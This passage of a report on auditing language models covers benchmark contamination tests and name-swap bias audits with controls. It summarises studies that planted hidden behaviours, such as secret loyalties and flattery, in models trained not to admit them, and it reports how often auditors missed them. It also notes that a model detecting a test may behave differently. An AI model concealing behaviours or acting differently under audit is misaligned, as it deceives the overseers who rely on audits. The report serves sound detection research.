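Subtracting the private gap from the public one therefore gives τ to within ρ. Subtracting the exam gap from the interview gap, as in the six-point example, amounts to assuming that ρ is zero.

The final interval must also account for the sampling error in both gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public gap is 10 points with an interval from 5 to 15, the private gap is 1 point with an interval from −7 to 9, and ρ is 2. The interval for τ then runs from 5 − 9 − 2 = −6 to 15 + 7 + 2 = 24. It includes zero, mostly because the private bank is small, so the result is inconclusive despite the clear public gap.

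The data cannot determine ρ. Opoku and Banahene fixed a range of values in advance and used two points as the main value. In simulations where the true mismatch was five points, the interval contained the true effect only 44.5% of the time with ρ at zero, 93.1% of the time with ρ at 2.5 points, and almost always with ρ at five points.

The audit followed a plan registered before the models were tested. It covered five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 200 questions each from GSM8K (school maths) and ARC-Challenge (science). Under the plan, an advantage would be claimed only if the intervals for both the public gap and τ excluded zero. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark met this rule.

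The researchers then simulated how often the rule would detect a ten-point advantage.

| Test | School maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Public gap alone, 200 questions | 96% | 100% |
| Full rule, with the actual private banks | 5% | 11% |
| Full rule, with 200 private questions | 13% | 36% |
| Full rule, with 800 public and 200 private questions | 58% | 87% |

When a model had no advantage and rewriting affected public and private questions equally, the full rule gave a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time. A positive result would therefore be informative, but the null results were not. If one model in ten has a ten-point advantage and the rest have none, a positive result raises the probability of an advantage from 10% to 75%, given a detection rate of 11% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. A null result lowers it only to 9%.

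The private bank was still useful because it showed that rewriting alone can produce a sizeable gap. When the models answered the science questions by writing a letter, two of them scored 8.8 points higher on the private originals than on the rewrites, with intervals that excluded zero, even though they could not have seen either version.

An auditor who ignores the bank's sampling error can also raise false alarms. With the originally planned scoring method, one model scored 8.8 points lower on the private originals, but with only 40 questions that could easily be chance. If the researchers had treated the figure as exact, they would have reported an advantage of 5 to 15 points on the public questions.

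### How much of the leak the audit missed

Opoku and Banahene next created a real leak. They trained four small models on the public wording of 100 of the maths questions, left another 100 out, and repeated the training with four random seeds. Relative to the left-out questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewrites that the models had never seen.

The audit compares the leaked wording with the rewrites, so it could detect only the six-point difference between them. It missed about 76% of the gain, with an interval from 50% to 113%. In one model, the gain was 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the rewrites, so the difference had the wrong sign.

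Planting an effect can also go wrong. In the first science experiment, the training text ended with the letter of the correct answer, but the scoring compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. The researchers had required proof that the leak worked before interpreting anything else, so they discarded the result. When they then trained the model on the text of the correct answers, accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked questions and 51 on the rewrites. The rewrites had kept the answer options word for word, and the audit's gap was −2 points.

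In a negative control on this procedure, the model was trained only on unrelated material. Its scores on the two sets of questions then differed by at most two points, so training alone did not create the large gains.

An audit for a forbidden attribute can also miss reliance when both versions of a file still signal the attribute. In the earlier example of an applicant with a revealing name, college and neighbourhood, the name swap captured 1.8 of the 9.7 points, so it missed 81% of the reliance. Replacing "women's chess club" with "chess club" would have the same problem if the applicant were still called Emily.

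The blind spot disappears if the edit changes every cue, or if the file contains only one. In Vohra and Ravikiran's files, only names indicated race and sex, so leftover cues were not a problem. But their result may not apply to real applications, which usually contain several cues.

An auditor who can retrain a model could measure how much the planned name swap misses. The auditor would train a copy to mark down one group, confirm that it does so on files containing all the cues to group membership, and then run the swap. If the copy marks women down by ten points but the swap changes scores by only two, the test detects a fifth of the planted reliance. This fraction is only a guide, because the employer's model may rely on different cues.

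### Experiments with planted biases

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often an auditor finds hidden behaviours planted in a model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A run could include nine wrong guesses and still count as a success, so these figures do not measure false alarms.

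In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta in a small Llama model. They trained the model to continue number sequences with the same probabilities as a copy instructed to have that preference. The training text never mentioned the preference. One automated auditor identified it in 37% of sessions for owls and 33% for Fanta, and another in 13% and 17%. The first auditor was told that someone had planted a preference, an advantage most auditors would not have.

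The researchers then trained a small add-on to make the original model imitate the suspect one. The add-on could capture only the strongest consistent differences, so it tended to exaggerate the preference. Detection rates rose to 70% and 100% for the first auditor and 30% and 67% for the second. The method requires access to the original model and to the suspect model's output probabilities. Talaei and colleagues leave open whether it would work for demographic stereotypes, which may involve many small differences instead of one strong one.

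*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured how often JANUS, a method that looks for features of a question associated with a model's mistakes, misses a real pattern or reports a false one. JANUS shuffles the features among questions to estimate how large a difference chance can produce, then checks any finding on separate questions. In simulations based on three audits with 115 to 160 questions each, it confirmed a planted difference of 5 to 15 percentage points in 0.4% to 9.7% of cases. The difference had to be at least 36 points for JANUS to find it 80% of the time. When no pattern existed, JANUS reported at least one in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits.

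The table includes the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, which found 34 of 40 planted biases.

| Study | What the researchers planted | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Instructions to decide by one concept and conceal it | 85% | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Not part of the measure |
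| Talaei and colleagues | A preference for owls or Fanta | 13% to 37%, or 30% to 100% with the add-on | Not part of the measure |
| Repantis and colleagues | Simulated differences of 5 to 15 points | 0.4% to 9.7% | 2.6% to 8.5% |
| Opoku and Banahene | A simulated ten-point advantage | 5% to 11% with the full rule | At most 0.4% |

The highest detection rate without an add-on came from instructions to "always" decide one way, while the small differences typical of real audits mostly went undetected. None of these experiments planted a three-point preference for one sex or race in a language model, so they cannot show how often a hiring audit would find one.

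### Reading the results together

An audit's design can produce a positive result. Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule paired Black names with weaker applications than white names. When they reworded their instructions, one version appeared to penalize Black names, which received an average rating of 3.01 compared with 3.43 for white names. Under the original instructions, however, the applications in the Black-name group already averaged 2.96 and those in the white-name group 3.39. After the researchers gave every application an equal number of names from each group, the rewording had almost no effect on the gap.

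The following table combines the three kinds of result. "Shift" means the 95% interval lies entirely outside the null range, and "none" means it lies entirely inside. Any other result is unclear, and the auditor should collect more cases before using the table.

| Main comparison | Control outcome or control edit | Positive control | Conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | None | Found | The model probably relies on the cue. With decision records, the qualifications that the control covers do not explain the gap, but others might | Repeat on new files, then edit each cue separately |
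| Shift | Similar shift | Found | Sensitivity to wording, or hidden qualifications, could explain the result | Use better-matched edits, or a two-proxy correction for records |
| Shift | None | Missed | The analysis or the positive control is faulty, so the shift is not yet reliable | Confirm that the planted effect exists, then rerun everything |
| None | None | Found at the smallest size that matters | Any effect of this cue is too small to matter under the conditions tested | Change all the known cues together and search for others |
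| None | Shift | Found | Reliance and another bias may be cancelling out | Find the cause of the control shift and correct for it |
| None | None | Missed | The result says nothing about reliance | Check that the edits reach the model and that the scoring can register a change |

These conclusions apply only to behaviour during an audit, because a model that detects a test, or a developer who expects one, may behave differently at other times.

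### What the report must contain

Bots and colleagues provide a checklist for reporting negative controls. For an audit of a model, their guidance means that the report should state

- the bias that each control is supposed to reveal, where that bias comes from and its expected direction;
- why the auditor chose these controls and this number of them, and why each should meet the no-effect and shared-bias conditions;
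- what the auditor decided in advance to count as a null result, and how to interpret it;
- whether the control comparison had enough cases to detect a bias that matters;
- the assumptions behind any correction or calibration, the checks on them, and the results before and after;
- any control result that led the auditor to abandon a dataset or method.

If several controls disagree, averaging their results can hide a real bias. Bots and colleagues mention the option of ranking the controls in advance by how likely they are to meet the conditions. The report should then give each result separately.

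The report on a language model audit should also identify the model version, the full prompt and the settings, and list the cues that the auditor changed and those left in place. It should give the detection rate of the complete decision rule, as Opoku and Banahene advise, because the main test alone may be far more sensitive. Priest recommends reporting differences between groups separately from the instability of individual decisions. Hai and Li recommend fixing the smallest effect of interest and the sample size before testing, so the report should include both, along with any later changes to the plan.

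A null finding should be specific enough for someone else to check. With invented numbers, it might read: "In 1,400 pairs of applications, replacing men's names with women's raised the interview rate by 0.4 percentage points more than replacing them with other men's names did (95% interval −1.4 to 2.2). The test detected a planted three-point shift in 82% of trials. We did not change hobbies, colleges or career breaks, so the model may still rely on those."
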